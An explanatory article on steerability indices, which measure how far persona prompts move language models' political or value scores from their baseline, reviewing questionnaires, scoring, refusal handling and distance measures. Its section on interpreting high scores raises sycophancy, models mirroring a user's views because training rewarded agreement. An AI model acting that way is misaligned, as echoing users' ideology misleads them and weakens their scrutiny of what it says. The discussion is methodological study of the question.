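# Steerability indices: measuring how far a prompt moves a language model's opinion scores from its baseline

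## What a steerability index measures

A steerability index measures how far a language model's answers to questions about opinions or values move when a prompt tells the model to take a particular view. Researchers ask the model the same questions with and without such a prompt, score both sets of answers, and compare the scores. Much of the published work concerns politics, but the method applies just as well to personality traits or moral outlooks.

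Suppose a model takes the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire from 2001 that asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 propositions. The model scores −4 on the test's economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). It then retakes the test with an instruction to answer as a committed conservative, and scores +3. A steerability index expresses this difference as one number.

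The economic scale is an *axis*, one dimension of opinion on which answers receive a score. The test has a second axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Each end of an axis is a *pole*, the score a model gets if every answer favors the same political side. A model that agrees with every proposition does not reach a pole, because agreement counts for the left on some propositions and for the right on others. The test's owners do not publish its scoring rule, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website. They found that 18 propositions determine the economic score. Each is worth about 1.11 points on average between its two extreme answers, for a total of 20 points from pole to pole. An *instrument* is a fixed set of questions together with its answer format and scoring rule.

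The scores a model gives with no steering prompt are its *baseline*. The instruction to answer as a conservative is a *persona prompt*. It usually sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The scores under the persona prompt form the *steered distribution*. Both sets of scores are distributions because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers and its scores can vary between runs of the questionnaire, so the −4 and the +3 are averages.

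### Why the default position is not enough

Political audits of language models have mostly reported only the baseline. They tend to place it left of centre on economics and on the libertarian side of social questions. But one cannot tell from a baseline of −4 whether a conservative persona prompt would move the model to +3, to +9 or not at all. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, imagine two models with identical baselines, one of which holds its position while the other shifts with the system prompt. Their audit of seven commercial models found something close to this. Six started in the same left-progressive quadrant, but their average movements under twelve persona prompts ranged from 24 points (DeepSeek-Chat v3.1) to 33 (Kimi K2) on 100-point axes.

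The baseline can also be hard to interpret on its own. Debevc and colleagues shuffle the answer options between runs, so a model that answers at random or always picks the first option averages out to the exact centre of the compass. A model that gives moderate answers also scores there. Persona prompts help distinguish these cases because a model that responds to the content of the propositions should give different scores as a socialist and as a conservative, while a model that guesses should not. They use the separation between personas alongside other evidence. A lack of separation would not by itself show that a model is guessing, since it might process the propositions and still give similar scores under both personas.

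### Who wants the number, and whether it should be high

Auditors of political bias want to measure steerability, and since 2025 United States federal agencies have had a legal reason to take an interest. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) restricts agencies to language models that are neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A conservative answer is therefore acceptable if the user asked the model to answer as a conservative, but may be a breach if the developer made it the default. To check, an agency would need separate baseline and steered scores. Guidance from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial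 Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lists what agencies may request from vendors, including results of bias evaluations, system prompts and tools for customizing a model's instructions. Neither document calls for a steerability index.

Developers also distinguish a model's baseline from how far users can move it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says the aim is to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control", which suggests a baseline near neutral and some movement on request. OpenAI also wants to limit that movement, and its *Intellectual freedom by design* says the model "shouldn't simply echo your view".

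*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) motivates the measure with pluralism, the position that AI systems should be able to represent many value systems and not just one average preference. On that view, a model is deficient if prompts cannot move it from its baseline.

A high score is not necessarily a good one. Bućan and colleagues offer two interpretations. The model may be able to express a range of views, so that it can serve a socialist and a conservative equally well. Or it may have learned to agree because training rewarded it, a habit researchers call sycophancy, in which case the index measures compliance. Both models would get the same score. The one piece of evidence they have against pure compliance is that three of their seven models moved less under the most extreme economic-left persona than under a milder one,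 whereas a model that merely mirrored its prompt should have moved further. This is suggestive at best, because an odd reaction to exaggerated prompt text would look the same, and they leave that explanation open.

Bućan and colleagues discuss a study in which Jan Batzner and colleagues put six commercial models in the roles of German parliamentary leaders. Batzner and colleagues argue that when a model answers as a conservative because somebody told it to, this is steerability, not sycophancy. The distinction seems sound for an explicit persona prompt, but it is less clear when the model infers the user's politics from hints. In *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026), the most effective prompts contained no instruction to adopt an ideology, only a few example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers. Bianchi and colleagues cite research in which people trusted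 inaccurate medical advice from an AI about as much as a doctor's, and they worry that users who hear their own ideology repeated will be less likely to examine what else the model tells them.

Low scores are also hard to judge, because they can reflect principled consistency, a refusal to engage with politics, or an inability to follow the prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that looks like inability. Under left-libertarian cues, three of the four smallest models tested (7 to 8 billion parameters) moved the wrong way on the economic axis, while every model above 70 billion parameters moved as intended.

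A steerability index does not measure the effect of who writes the persona prompt, because the same text produces the same shift whoever typed it. A user who writes the prompt gets the answers he asked for, but if a platform writes it, its users may get a political default that they can neither see nor contest, a danger that Bućan and colleagues also raise. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had already warned that steerability, though useful for personalization, could worsen polarization and create echo chambers. They offered their measures as probes of a model's behaviour and asked developers not to optimize for them indiscriminately.

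### From matching a group to leaving a baseline

Santurkar and colleagues, however, used "steerability" for a different quantity, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's answer distribution matched that of a group it was told to imitate. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, so each question came with real answers from up to 60 demographic groups. They tested steering on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. They specified the group in one of three ways: as the model's answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical reply, or as an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. For each question, they kept whichever way worked best.

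The prompt moved most of the nine models modestly closer to the target group's opinions. The gains were about the same size for every group, so a model that matched some groups better than others by default still did so when prompted.

In a 2025 paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research compared a model's answers with its own baseline rather than with those of a human group. They used statements along 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to risk. They put some of the statements in the system prompt as principles for the model to follow, then asked the model whether it would say other statements from the same dimension. Each dimension has two indices, one per direction, which measure the shift from the baseline relative to the full range of the scale. The baseline matters because models start from very different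 positions on the scale. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, already scored so close to the high end of openness that it had almost no *headroom* in that direction. Headroom is the distance between the baseline and the pole that the prompt aims at. A weak response to a prompt for more openness would therefore have been little evidence that the model resisted steering.

The political audits of 2025 and 2026 also measure movement, mostly from the baseline and on a larger scale. Bernardelle and colleagues ran the Political Compass Test on seven open-weight models under 200,000 synthetic persona descriptions, first without any political label and then with one. Even without a label, the personas spread the answers over 14 to 35 percent of the compass for the smallest models and up to 49 percent for the largest. Bućan and colleagues wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words, at three intensities,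 and collected 63,700 answers. Debevc and colleagues varied language, wording and answer format across 300 configurations for each persona to test how much of the movement depends on these details. Bianchi and colleagues define "plasticity" as the score under left-wing prompting minus the score under right-wing prompting, so their measure doesn't use the baseline.

The older sense of "steerability" is still in use. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a model's "ability to adapt to represent the opinion of a target demographic group", and tests it against the group's real answers. This measures how closely the model matches the group, which can easily differ from how far the model moves. Suppose real conservatives average +3 on the economic axis, with a wide spread. A model that jumps from −4 to +9 has moved a great deal but resembles them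 poorly, while a model that goes from +2 to +3 has hardly moved but may match them very well.

In OpinionQA, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, even without steering. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99 percent. Democrats disagree among themselves more than that, and Santurkar and colleagues described the result as close to caricature. An index that measures movement from the baseline would reward a persona prompt for producing such answers, because they lie near one end of the opinion scale, while an index that measures how well the answers match the group's real opinions would penalize them.

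Match does not place a model on an axis. The older model davinci scored 0.772 against very conservative respondents and 0.768 against very liberal ones, nearly the same score for two groups that disagree about most things. Match also requires a survey of the group in question, whereas movement requires no human respondents. Bućan and colleagues could therefore test a revolutionary economic leftist, for whom no Pew sample exists, but the movement score doesn't show whether the steered answers resemble those of any actual person.

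Confusing closeness to a target group with distance from the baseline leads to false comparisons. Santurkar and colleagues found that steering helped only modestly, and three years later Bućan and colleagues found that the choice of system prompt explained about 88 to 93 percent of the variation in scores on their main axes. The first study measured how close brief demographic prompts brought a model to surveyed groups. The second measured how far a model's scores moved under long ideological prompts that were written to span the political range. Both results could hold for the same model, so they don't show that models have become far more steerable, although perhaps they have.

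### Four families of index

Each family of movement measures gives a different number for the model that went from −4 to +3. The raw distance, or *displacement*, is the gap between the baseline and steered scores, here 7 points. A *range-scaled index* divides the shift toward a pole by the distance between the two poles, which gives 7/20, or 0.35. A *headroom share* divides the same shift by the distance from the baseline to that pole, here the 14 points from −4 to +10, which gives 0.5. The *span*, or reach, is the gap between the scores under two persona prompts and does not depend on the baseline. If the model scores −8 as a committed socialist, its span is the 11 points from −8 to +3.

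## Collecting baseline and steered scores

Every index needs two sets of scores. To collect them, researchers must decide which questions to ask, what to put in the baseline prompt, how to write the persona prompts and how forceful to make them, how to extract an answer from the model's output, how to score it, and how many times to repeat the procedure. Miehling and colleagues, Bućan and colleagues, and Bianchi and colleagues made nearly all of these decisions differently.

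### Choosing the items

Miehling and colleagues took their items from an Anthropic dataset that covers 133 dimensions (traits and views). Each dimension has 1,000 short statements, half for the trait or view ("It is important to be kind") and half against it ("I am cold and aloof"). A preference model, trained to rate text, gave each label a confidence between 0.5 (chance) and 1. The researchers kept only statements with a confidence of at least 0.85, and only dimensions with 300 such statements in each direction. That left 70 dimensions, which they cut to 32 to save computing time. In each direction, they used 100 statements for steering and the other 200 for profiling, their term for measuring the model's position on a dimension. This split prevents a model from scoring well by agreeing with a sentence from its own prompt.

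Each dimension in this dataset runs from a trait to its denial, so "politically liberal" and "politically conservative" are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one. Without steering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, scored 0.990 on the first and 0.584 on the second, on scales from 0 to 1. A prompt that lowers its liberal score therefore does not necessarily make it more conservative. Because each statement belongs to only one dimension, the benchmark does not show whether steering a model along one dimension also moves it along another.

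Bućan and colleagues used a 70-item questionnaire in the style of 8values, a public political quiz with economic, diplomatic, government and society axes. One proposition can count toward several axes, so a prompt's side effects on axes it doesn't address become visible. In a follow-up, four personas that took positions only on economics and government also moved the society scores, which spread over 32 to 62 points depending on the model. However, the shared propositions may account for some of this spread. A familiar quiz allows comparison with earlier audits, but its questions have probably been online long enough for models to have seen them in training.

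Bianchi and colleagues wrote new questions partly for that reason. They started from a 1996 questionnaire by Jan Clifford Lester with ten questions on economic freedom and ten on personal freedom, such as whether all voluntary sports should be legal, however violent. They had ChatGPT expand it to 100 questions per axis, checked the result with other language models, and reviewed it by hand. Fatigue is not a concern with language models, so there is little reason to keep a questionnaire short, and a longer one gives a finer scale. One changed answer moves the score by a hundredth of the axis when there are 100 questions, compared with a tenth when there are ten. In the original set, "yes" always favours freedom, so a model that tends to answer yes will look libertarian unless the researcher also asks the questions in reverse.

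### Fixing the baseline prompt

An unsteered model still needs a prompt with instructions on how to answer. In Miehling and colleagues' protocol, the baseline system prompt defines "yes" to mean that the statement is something the model would say and "no" to mean that it is not. The steered prompt adds only an opening line, "You abide by the following principles", and the principles themselves. Any difference in the answers must then come from the added text, but not necessarily from its meaning, so some studies also run a neutral control prompt. Bućan and colleagues replaced the default system prompt with the persona description, followed by the standard instruction on answer format.

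Bianchi and colleagues collected no baseline because their plasticity measure does not need one. This saves a third of the work and is enough to measure the span between the left-steered and right-steered scores. However, the span is the same for a model that moved 20 points left and none to the right as for one that moved 10 points each way.

The baseline also depends on the answer format. Miehling and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether it often starts arguments with people and let it answer in free text. Without steering, it replied that it was an AI assistant with no personal opinions. With a principle about helping others in the prompt, it wrote that it tries to avoid conflict, a clear change from its first answer. But when the unsteered model had to answer yes or no to statements about agreeableness, it scored 0.978 out of 1, which left almost no room for steering to raise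 the score. Neither baseline is wrong, but a researcher has to choose one, and the choice will strongly affect a headroom share in particular.

### Writing the persona prompts

A persona prompt can be a label, a list of principles, a portrait or a set of worked examples. Bianchi and colleagues tried three forms. The first was a single sentence, such as an instruction to behave as a person with a left or right ideology. The second added a position on each of nine topics, including vaccine mandates, gun control and healthcare. In the third, they left the system prompt unchanged and put four questions on these topics in the user prompt, with left-wing or right-wing answers as examples. The left-wing answer to every question was at first "yes", so the model might have learned only to say "yes". To prevent this, they wrote a counterpart for each topic to which the right-wing answer was "yes",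 and mixed the two kinds at random.

Most of the models in Bianchi and colleagues' first experiments, including GPT-4.1, barely moved under the one-sentence label, and the nine positions hardly helped. The examples worked better, mainly on the economic axis. Bućan and colleagues got large shifts from system prompts in all seven of their models, but they used long portraits instead of labels or lists. They also tested large commercial models, while Bianchi and colleagues' first experiments mostly used models of one to eight billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, did respond to Bianchi and colleagues' system prompts, which suggests that the model matters more than where the prompt is placed. GPT-4.1 weakens that explanation somewhat, because it is also a commercial model and barely moved. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

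The portraits address the model in the second person ("You believe...") and follow a common template, so the left-wing and right-wing versions differ in content but not in style. They have the advantage of resembling the system prompts that companies write. But each of the twelve has only one wording, so the effect of a portrait's politics can't be separated from the effect of its phrasing. Miehling and colleagues avoid this problem by repeatedly drawing principles at random from a pool of 100 for each direction. Their prompts are less natural, however, and closely resemble the test items. For example, a model may be told that it is important to do a thorough job and then asked whether it takes "a haphazard approach to tasks". If its score does not move under such a prompt, that is strong evidence of resistance, but a large shift shows only that the model can apply a principle to a closely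 related statement.

Prompts for the two poles should be equally forceful, because otherwise a difference between directions may come from the wording of the prompts. The template of Bućan and colleagues helps with this, as does the rule in Miehling and colleagues that both directions get the same number of statements, but neither guarantees equal force. Label confidence measures how clearly a statement belongs to its side, not how strongly it is worded.

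### Setting their strength

Miehling and colleagues set a prompt's strength by the number of principles in it, which they call *k* or the steering budget. Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of example questions from one to nine. Other teams can easily reproduce such counts, but adding a second principle doesn't double the strength if it only repeats the first. Bućan and colleagues changed the tone. Their moderate personas use hedged language, and their most extreme ones use absolute language. The hardline authoritarian's description includes the phrase "control as salvation", and the revolutionary leftist regards all wealth as theft. This is closer to how people differ in politics, but the order of the three levels depends on the judgment of whoever wrote them. With either method, researchers should fix the strengths before looking at the results, since an index can rise or fall with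 the strength used.

### Reading an answer off the output

A questionnaire needs one answer from a short list, but language models produce text. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to language models, sorts the methods for getting an answer into three groups. The researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option, restrict the model to writing a valid option, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. Under a restricted format, the model can also write a percentage for every option, called a "verbalized distribution", but these percentages may not match how often it would choose each one.

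Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight such methods on four political surveys and ten open-weight models, using 32 million simulated answers. They aimed to predict real respondents' answers, but one of their tests is directly relevant to measuring a shift. They asked the same questions with the options written out or replaced by letters, and in the original or reversed order, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, using the probabilities of the first *token* (a word or word fragment) scored only 0.27. Restricting the model to a valid option scored 0.74, and classifying free-text answers afterwards scored 0.76.

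The popular method of reading a model's answer from its first token can be unreliable, partly because the model may begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token doesn't contain the answer. Subtracting the baseline would partly cancel a preference for, say, option A if that preference were the same with and without a persona prompt, but we can't assume it is.

Miehling and colleagues use token probabilities in a way that works even when the model's most likely first word is neither "yes" nor "no". They append each of these two answers to the prompt in turn, compare the logarithms of their probabilities (*log-probabilities*), and record the more likely one. The method is fast and never yields an invalid answer, but it requires access to log-probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. When they had the models write their answers in a fixed format instead, many followed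 the format much less reliably once the prompt contained steering statements. A protocol that discards unreadable answers would therefore lose more of them from the steered set than from the baseline.

Bućan and colleagues asked for exactly one of five labels, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and sampled the answers at a *temperature* of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Near zero, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it samples answers according to the probabilities it assigns them. Sampling a label works with any commercial model, but they concede that it may exaggerate steerability, because a model with a mixed view has to pick a side.

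Free-text answers can preserve a mixed view, but they need a grader. Miehling and colleagues had GPT-4o rank a few free-text answers by agreeableness, and the ranking was consistent with their index. They did not grade the whole benchmark this way because it would be hard to separate the grading model's biases from what they wanted to measure.

### From answers to a profile

Bućan and colleagues score the five labels as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, multiply each score by the proposition's weight on each axis, and convert the totals to scales from 0 to 100. The equal steps between labels are an assumption. Under it, a persona that changes an answer from "agree" to "strongly agree" adds as much movement as one that changes it from "neutral" to "agree", although only the second makes the model take a side.

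Miehling and colleagues represent a model's position on a dimension by a *beta distribution*, a curve showing how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is as the probability that the model answers in the positive direction. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). A "yes" to a positive statement or a "no" to a negative one raises α, and the opposite answers raise β. Each increase is 2(*c* − 0.5), where *c* is the label confidence, so an answer adds nothing when *c* is 0.5 and adds 1 when *c* is 1.

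For example, the statement "I'm adversarial and antagonistic" has a negative label for agreeableness, with a confidence of 0.9782. If the model answers "no", the answer counts as agreeable, and α increases by 2 × (0.9782 − 0.5) = 0.9564. With α and β both starting at 0.5, α becomes 1.4564, and the mean rises from 0.5 to 1.4564/1.9564, or 0.744. If the model then also answers "no" to "It is important to be kind", a positive statement with a confidence of 0.96155, β increases by 0.9231 to 1.4231, and the mean falls to 1.4564/2.8795, or 0.506.

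Miehling and colleagues do not give the starting values of α and β, but their published baselines are consistent with 0.5. Each profile appears to rest on 50 questions, 25 per direction. If both values start at 0.5, 50 answers in the same direction give a mean of 50.5/51, or 0.990, which matches several of the baselines. If both start at 1, another common choice, the mean cannot exceed 51/52, or 0.981. Because the starting values are above zero, the mean cannot reach exactly 0 or 1, however one-sided the model's answers.

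The confidence weights matter less than they appear to in the formula, because every answer that passes the 0.85 filter adds between 0.7 and 1. The width of the curve depends mostly on the number of questions and on how evenly the answers are divided. It doesn't reflect how sure the model was of any single answer, so a model that puts 51 percent on "yes" adds as much to its profile as one that puts 99 percent on it.

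### The most probable answer or the mean probability

Bianchi and colleagues scored their results in two ways, which shows how much this loss of information can matter. One score counts the questions to which "yes" is the more probable answer, and the other averages the probability of "yes" over all questions. Under the system prompts, Gemma2:2b (a Google model with two billion parameters), GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved markedly on both axes by the first score but much less by the second. Examples in the user prompt were more effective, but these models again showed the largest shifts in their most probable answers and only limited shifts in the average probability.

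Counting only the most probable answer to a yes-or-no question applies a threshold at 50 percent. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the recorded answer changes from 0 to 1, but if it falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the recorded answer stays at 1. The table shows the effect on a questionnaire of 100 questions when, for simplicity, every question has the same probability of "yes".

| Probability of "yes" under the left prompt | Under the right prompt | Shift in the number of "yes" answers | Shift in mean probability |
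|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 100 questions | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 questions | 40 points |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 100 questions | 90 points |

Measured by the count, the first model is completely steerable and the second is not steerable at all, although the second model's probabilities changed four times as much. Gemma2:2b shows a large shift in the count but a small one in the mean. One would expect this from a model that is close to undecided on many questions, so that the prompt can change its answers by shifting the probabilities slightly.

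For the two GPT-5 models there may be a second cause. OpenAI did not make their probabilities available, so Bianchi and colleagues asked each question ten times at the highest possible temperature and used the share of "yes" answers. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities toward one half. At a temperature of 2, a 90 percent chance of "yes" falls to 75 percent and a 10 percent chance rises to 25, so a true shift of 80 points shrinks to 50. (Both models reason before they answer, so the real effect may not follow this arithmetic exactly.) The problem for the count is that ten runs are too few to reliably show which answer is more likely. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.55, ten runs give a majority for "yes" only about half the time, a tie about a quarter of the time, and a majority for "no" otherwise. The contrast between Gemma2:2b's two scores is clearer evidence, because that model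 ran locally and its probabilities could be read directly.

Temperature connects the two scores. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds of "yes" to the power 1/*T*. For the first model in the table, the average over many samples would differ between the prompts by 10 points at a temperature of 1, by 14 points at the 0.7 that Bućan and colleagues used, and by 76 points at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the difference approaches the 100 points given by the count. The count suits an application that always takes the model's top answer, because users will see the flips, while the average is closer to what users get from a chatbot that samples its replies. A study that reports only one score should at least state the temperature, and a study that has the probabilities can easily report both.

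Temperature matters less when the persona strongly determines the model's answers. Bućan and colleagues repeated their hardline authoritarian condition with DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 at a temperature of 0.1 and measured a displacement of 41 points, compared with 46 at 0.7.

### Repeating the measurement

Bućan and colleagues collected 63,700 answers by running every combination of 70 propositions, seven models and 13 conditions ten times. The repeated runs measure how much the scores vary because of random sampling. In the DeepSeek condition just mentioned, the economic score had a standard deviation of 4.7 points from run to run, so the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 4.7/√10, or 1.5 points, which is small compared with a shift of 46 points.

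Ten runs of the same prompt don't show how the score would change under a slightly different wording. Miehling and colleagues ran five trials per model and drew new statements, so their averages also cover some variation in content. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave seven models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of every proposition. Paraphrases are usually a better use of a fixed budget than repeated runs. Once sampling noise is down to a point or two, more identical runs only make the estimate more precise for one arbitrary wording. Paraphrases average out the noise just as well and also show how much the wording matters.

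### Refusals

A model may decline to answer, write something that matches none of the options, or return nothing because the connection failed. Bućan and colleagues found that their software had been silently recording such cases as "neutral". They changed it to retry once with the identical prompt, keep missing answers as missing, and leave them out of both the total and the maximum possible score. The error had shifted scores by at most 0.124 points on either main axis, because few answers were missing. Only ten remained missing in the main data after the retries.

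The error grows quickly as refusals increase. Suppose a model refuses five of ten propositions in the baseline and gives the most left-wing answer, −2, to the other five. Its baseline score is −1 if refusals are coded as neutral and −2 if they are excluded. With a left-wing persona, it then answers all ten with −2. The measured shift is one point, a quarter of the scale, if refusals are coded as neutral, and zero if they are excluded. Neither result is known to be correct, because the model gave no opinion on the five propositions it refused. Its willingness to answer did change, and this should be reported as a separate number.

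Refusals are also unevenly spread. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, gave the simulated user a random political identity, and recorded separately whether a system took a position and which one. Google's Gemma refused every user who asked about abortion. Coding these refusals as the midpoint would make Gemma appear to hold a centrist position that doesn't change with the user. If a model answers some users and refuses others, the same coding makes a difference in refusals look like a difference in opinion.

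Leaving refusals out can also distort the comparison. Timoneda found that Claude answered questions about abortion for 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Averaging only the available answers would compare about a third of that group with almost none of the others. The same problem can occur when the model answers different questions at baseline and under a persona prompt. A researcher can restrict the comparison to questions answered in both conditions, or calculate the shift twice, setting every missing answer first to one pole and then to the other, and report the range.

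Dropping difficult questions from the whole study can lose useful information. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models with European survey respondents, excluded every question that at least one model refused completely. The excluded questions included one asking respondents to place themselves on the left-right scale, which is for many purposes the most informative political question in the survey.

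Finding refusals takes care. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a filter that removed texts containing phrases such as "I can't" and texts of fewer than 50 characters. At first it missed several refusals because they contained a curved apostrophe and the search pattern had a straight one. The filter was applied only to the written explanations, because a valid numerical rating can be one character long and would fail the length rule. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used another language model to sort each text into one of five positions or a sixth category for refusals. Of 146,350 texts on Swedish political issues, 0.9 percent were refusals, with rates from 0.1 percent for Mistral to 2.9 percent for DeepSeek.

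Refusal rates also depend on the format. In *Think Again!* (2025), OpenAI's GPT models refused far less often when they reasoned before answering than when they had to answer directly. A baseline with direct answers and a steered condition with reasoning would therefore differ even if the persona had no effect. Giving models an explicit option to decline may have little effect on the scores. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "skip" or "prefer not to answer" option to tests of social bias, and the measured preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points. Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek permission to refuse under three of their extreme personas, and it refused in 5 of 420 cases. They ran this check on only one model and only under personas, where one would least expect refusals. In their follow-up experiments, all the missing answers came from Claude's unsteered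 baseline.

### Neutral answers

A neutral answer is valid and should be scored zero, but it can mean several things. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) notes that in personality research, people choose the middle option because neither side fits, they lack information, they do not understand the question, or their answer would depend on the situation. A language model's neutral answer may also be a polite refusal. Timoneda counts a reply without a position as a refusal, whereas Bućan and colleagues count the label "neutral" as an opinion in the centre.

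The distinction between neutral answers and refusals matters for this data. In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose "neutral" in 6.4 percent of its answers and Qwen3.6 Max Preview in 81.6 percent. Counting Qwen's neutral answers as refusals would leave less than a fifth of its baseline.

A high neutral rate keeps a model's score near the middle of the scale. On an axis from 0 to 100 with equally weighted propositions, a model that is neutral 81.6 percent of the time can be at most 9.2 points from the midpoint, even if all its other answers are extreme and on the same side, so it has at least 40.8 points of headroom in both directions. A model that is neutral 6.4 percent of the time could be up to 46.8 points from the midpoint, with 3.2 points of headroom on one side and 96.8 on the other. The real questionnaire has unequal weights and four axes, so these figures are only illustrative,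 but they show why the first model can look responsive to every persona and the second responsive in only one direction.

Bućan and colleagues note that a model which often abstains in the baseline has more room to take sides under a persona, and that readers can't see this if the displacement is reported without the neutral rate. Consistent with this, Qwen had the second-highest average displacement of the seven models, 33.3 points, and Gemini the second-lowest, 26.5. Two models are not much evidence, though, and neutral answers in the baseline do not always raise the average displacement. When the baseline lies between the two steered positions on an axis, the shifts in the two directions add up to the distance between those positions, so neutral answers change how that total is divided but not its size. They can still raise the average displacement if a persona that concerns only social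 questions also leads a previously neutral model to take sides on economic ones.

The more basic problem is that one number combines shifts from neutral to a side with shifts from one side to the other. Across the seven models, neutral answers fell from 37.9 percent at baseline to 1.9 percent under the revolutionary leftist persona, which explains some of the movement, but models also switched sides on some propositions. An auditor worried about a hidden political default will care mainly about the switches, and can separate them by checking whether the baseline answer to each proposition was neutral or on the opposite side.

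## Measuring the distance between two score distributions

Suppose two models each answer one question many times on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), where agreement is the conservative answer. At baseline, both models' shares of the five answers are (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). Under a conservative persona prompt, model A's shares change to (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) and model B's to (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4). Model A's answers have moved toward the conservative end, while model B's have split toward both ends and are no more conservative on average. Model B still gets the higher score on several of the most common distance measures.

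### Means and centroids

The simplest measure is the difference in means. Write *p*ₖ for the baseline share of answer *k* and *q*ₖ for its share under the persona prompt. Then

difference in means = Σ *k*·*q*ₖ − Σ *k*·*p*ₖ

The baseline mean is 3.0. Model A's steered mean is 3.9, a shift of +0.9 steps, and model B's is 3.0, a shift of zero. The difference in means accounts for the order of the answers, and its sign gives the direction of the movement. However, it does not detect the change in model B's distribution, which left the mean the same.

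*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures steerability as the gap between a model's highest and lowest mean endorsement of limits on rights. In practice, this is the gap between a persona that favors government authority and one that favors individual rights. For its other comparisons, such as between a model's ratings and its free-text answers, the paper uses a distance between whole distributions, because different distributions can have the same mean.

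When an instrument has several axes, each set of scores has an average position on all of them, its *centroid*. The Euclidean distance between two centroids is the straight line from one to the other:

distance = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …)

where each Δ is the difference in means on one axis. A model that goes from (−4, −3) to (+3, +1) on the Political Compass has shifts of 7 and 4 points, and a distance of √65, or 8.1.

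Euclidean distance squares the shift on each axis, which removes its sign. Suppose a persona prompt asks for an authoritarian leftist. A model that moves 3 points left and 4 points toward the authoritarian end gets a distance of 5, and so does a model that moves 3 points left and 4 points toward the libertarian end. In practice, Debevc and colleagues found that their authoritarian-left persona failed to move most of their eight models in the intended direction on the social axis. A study that reports centroid distances should therefore also report the shift on each axis.

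The formula also treats a point on one axis as equal to a point on another, even if one axis is noisier. In the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, 43 propositions determine the social score and 18 determine the economic score, so each economic answer counts for more. If a model answers at random, the economic score has a variance of 3.91 and the social score has a variance of 1.54. A 2-point shift is therefore weaker evidence of steering on the economic axis than on the social axis. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation of its axis corrects for this, but the result is no longer in compass points.

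### Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence

*Total variation* adds up the changes in the share of each answer and halves the sum, because every gain is some other answer's loss:

total variation = ½ Σ |*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

The total variation distance between two score distributions is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. On this measure, model A scores 0.4 and model B scores 0.6.

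*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, *m*ₖ = ½(*p*ₖ + *q*ₖ). It starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(*p*‖*m*) = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ), a standard measure of how badly *m* predicts answers drawn from *p*. Then

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ D(*p*‖*m*) + ½ D(*q*‖*m*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. Model A scores 0.10 and model B scores 0.25. D(*p*‖*q*), which compares *p* with *q* directly, is simpler but becomes infinite whenever the persona prompt removes an answer that the model sometimes gave before, as it does for model A with "strongly disagree". This would happen often, because language models often give some options almost no probability. Some studies report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

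Neither measure has a sign or depends on the order of the answers. If a model that always answered "neutral" now always answers "agree", total variation is 1 and Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2. Both values would be the same if it now always answered "strongly agree", although that is twice as far from "neutral".

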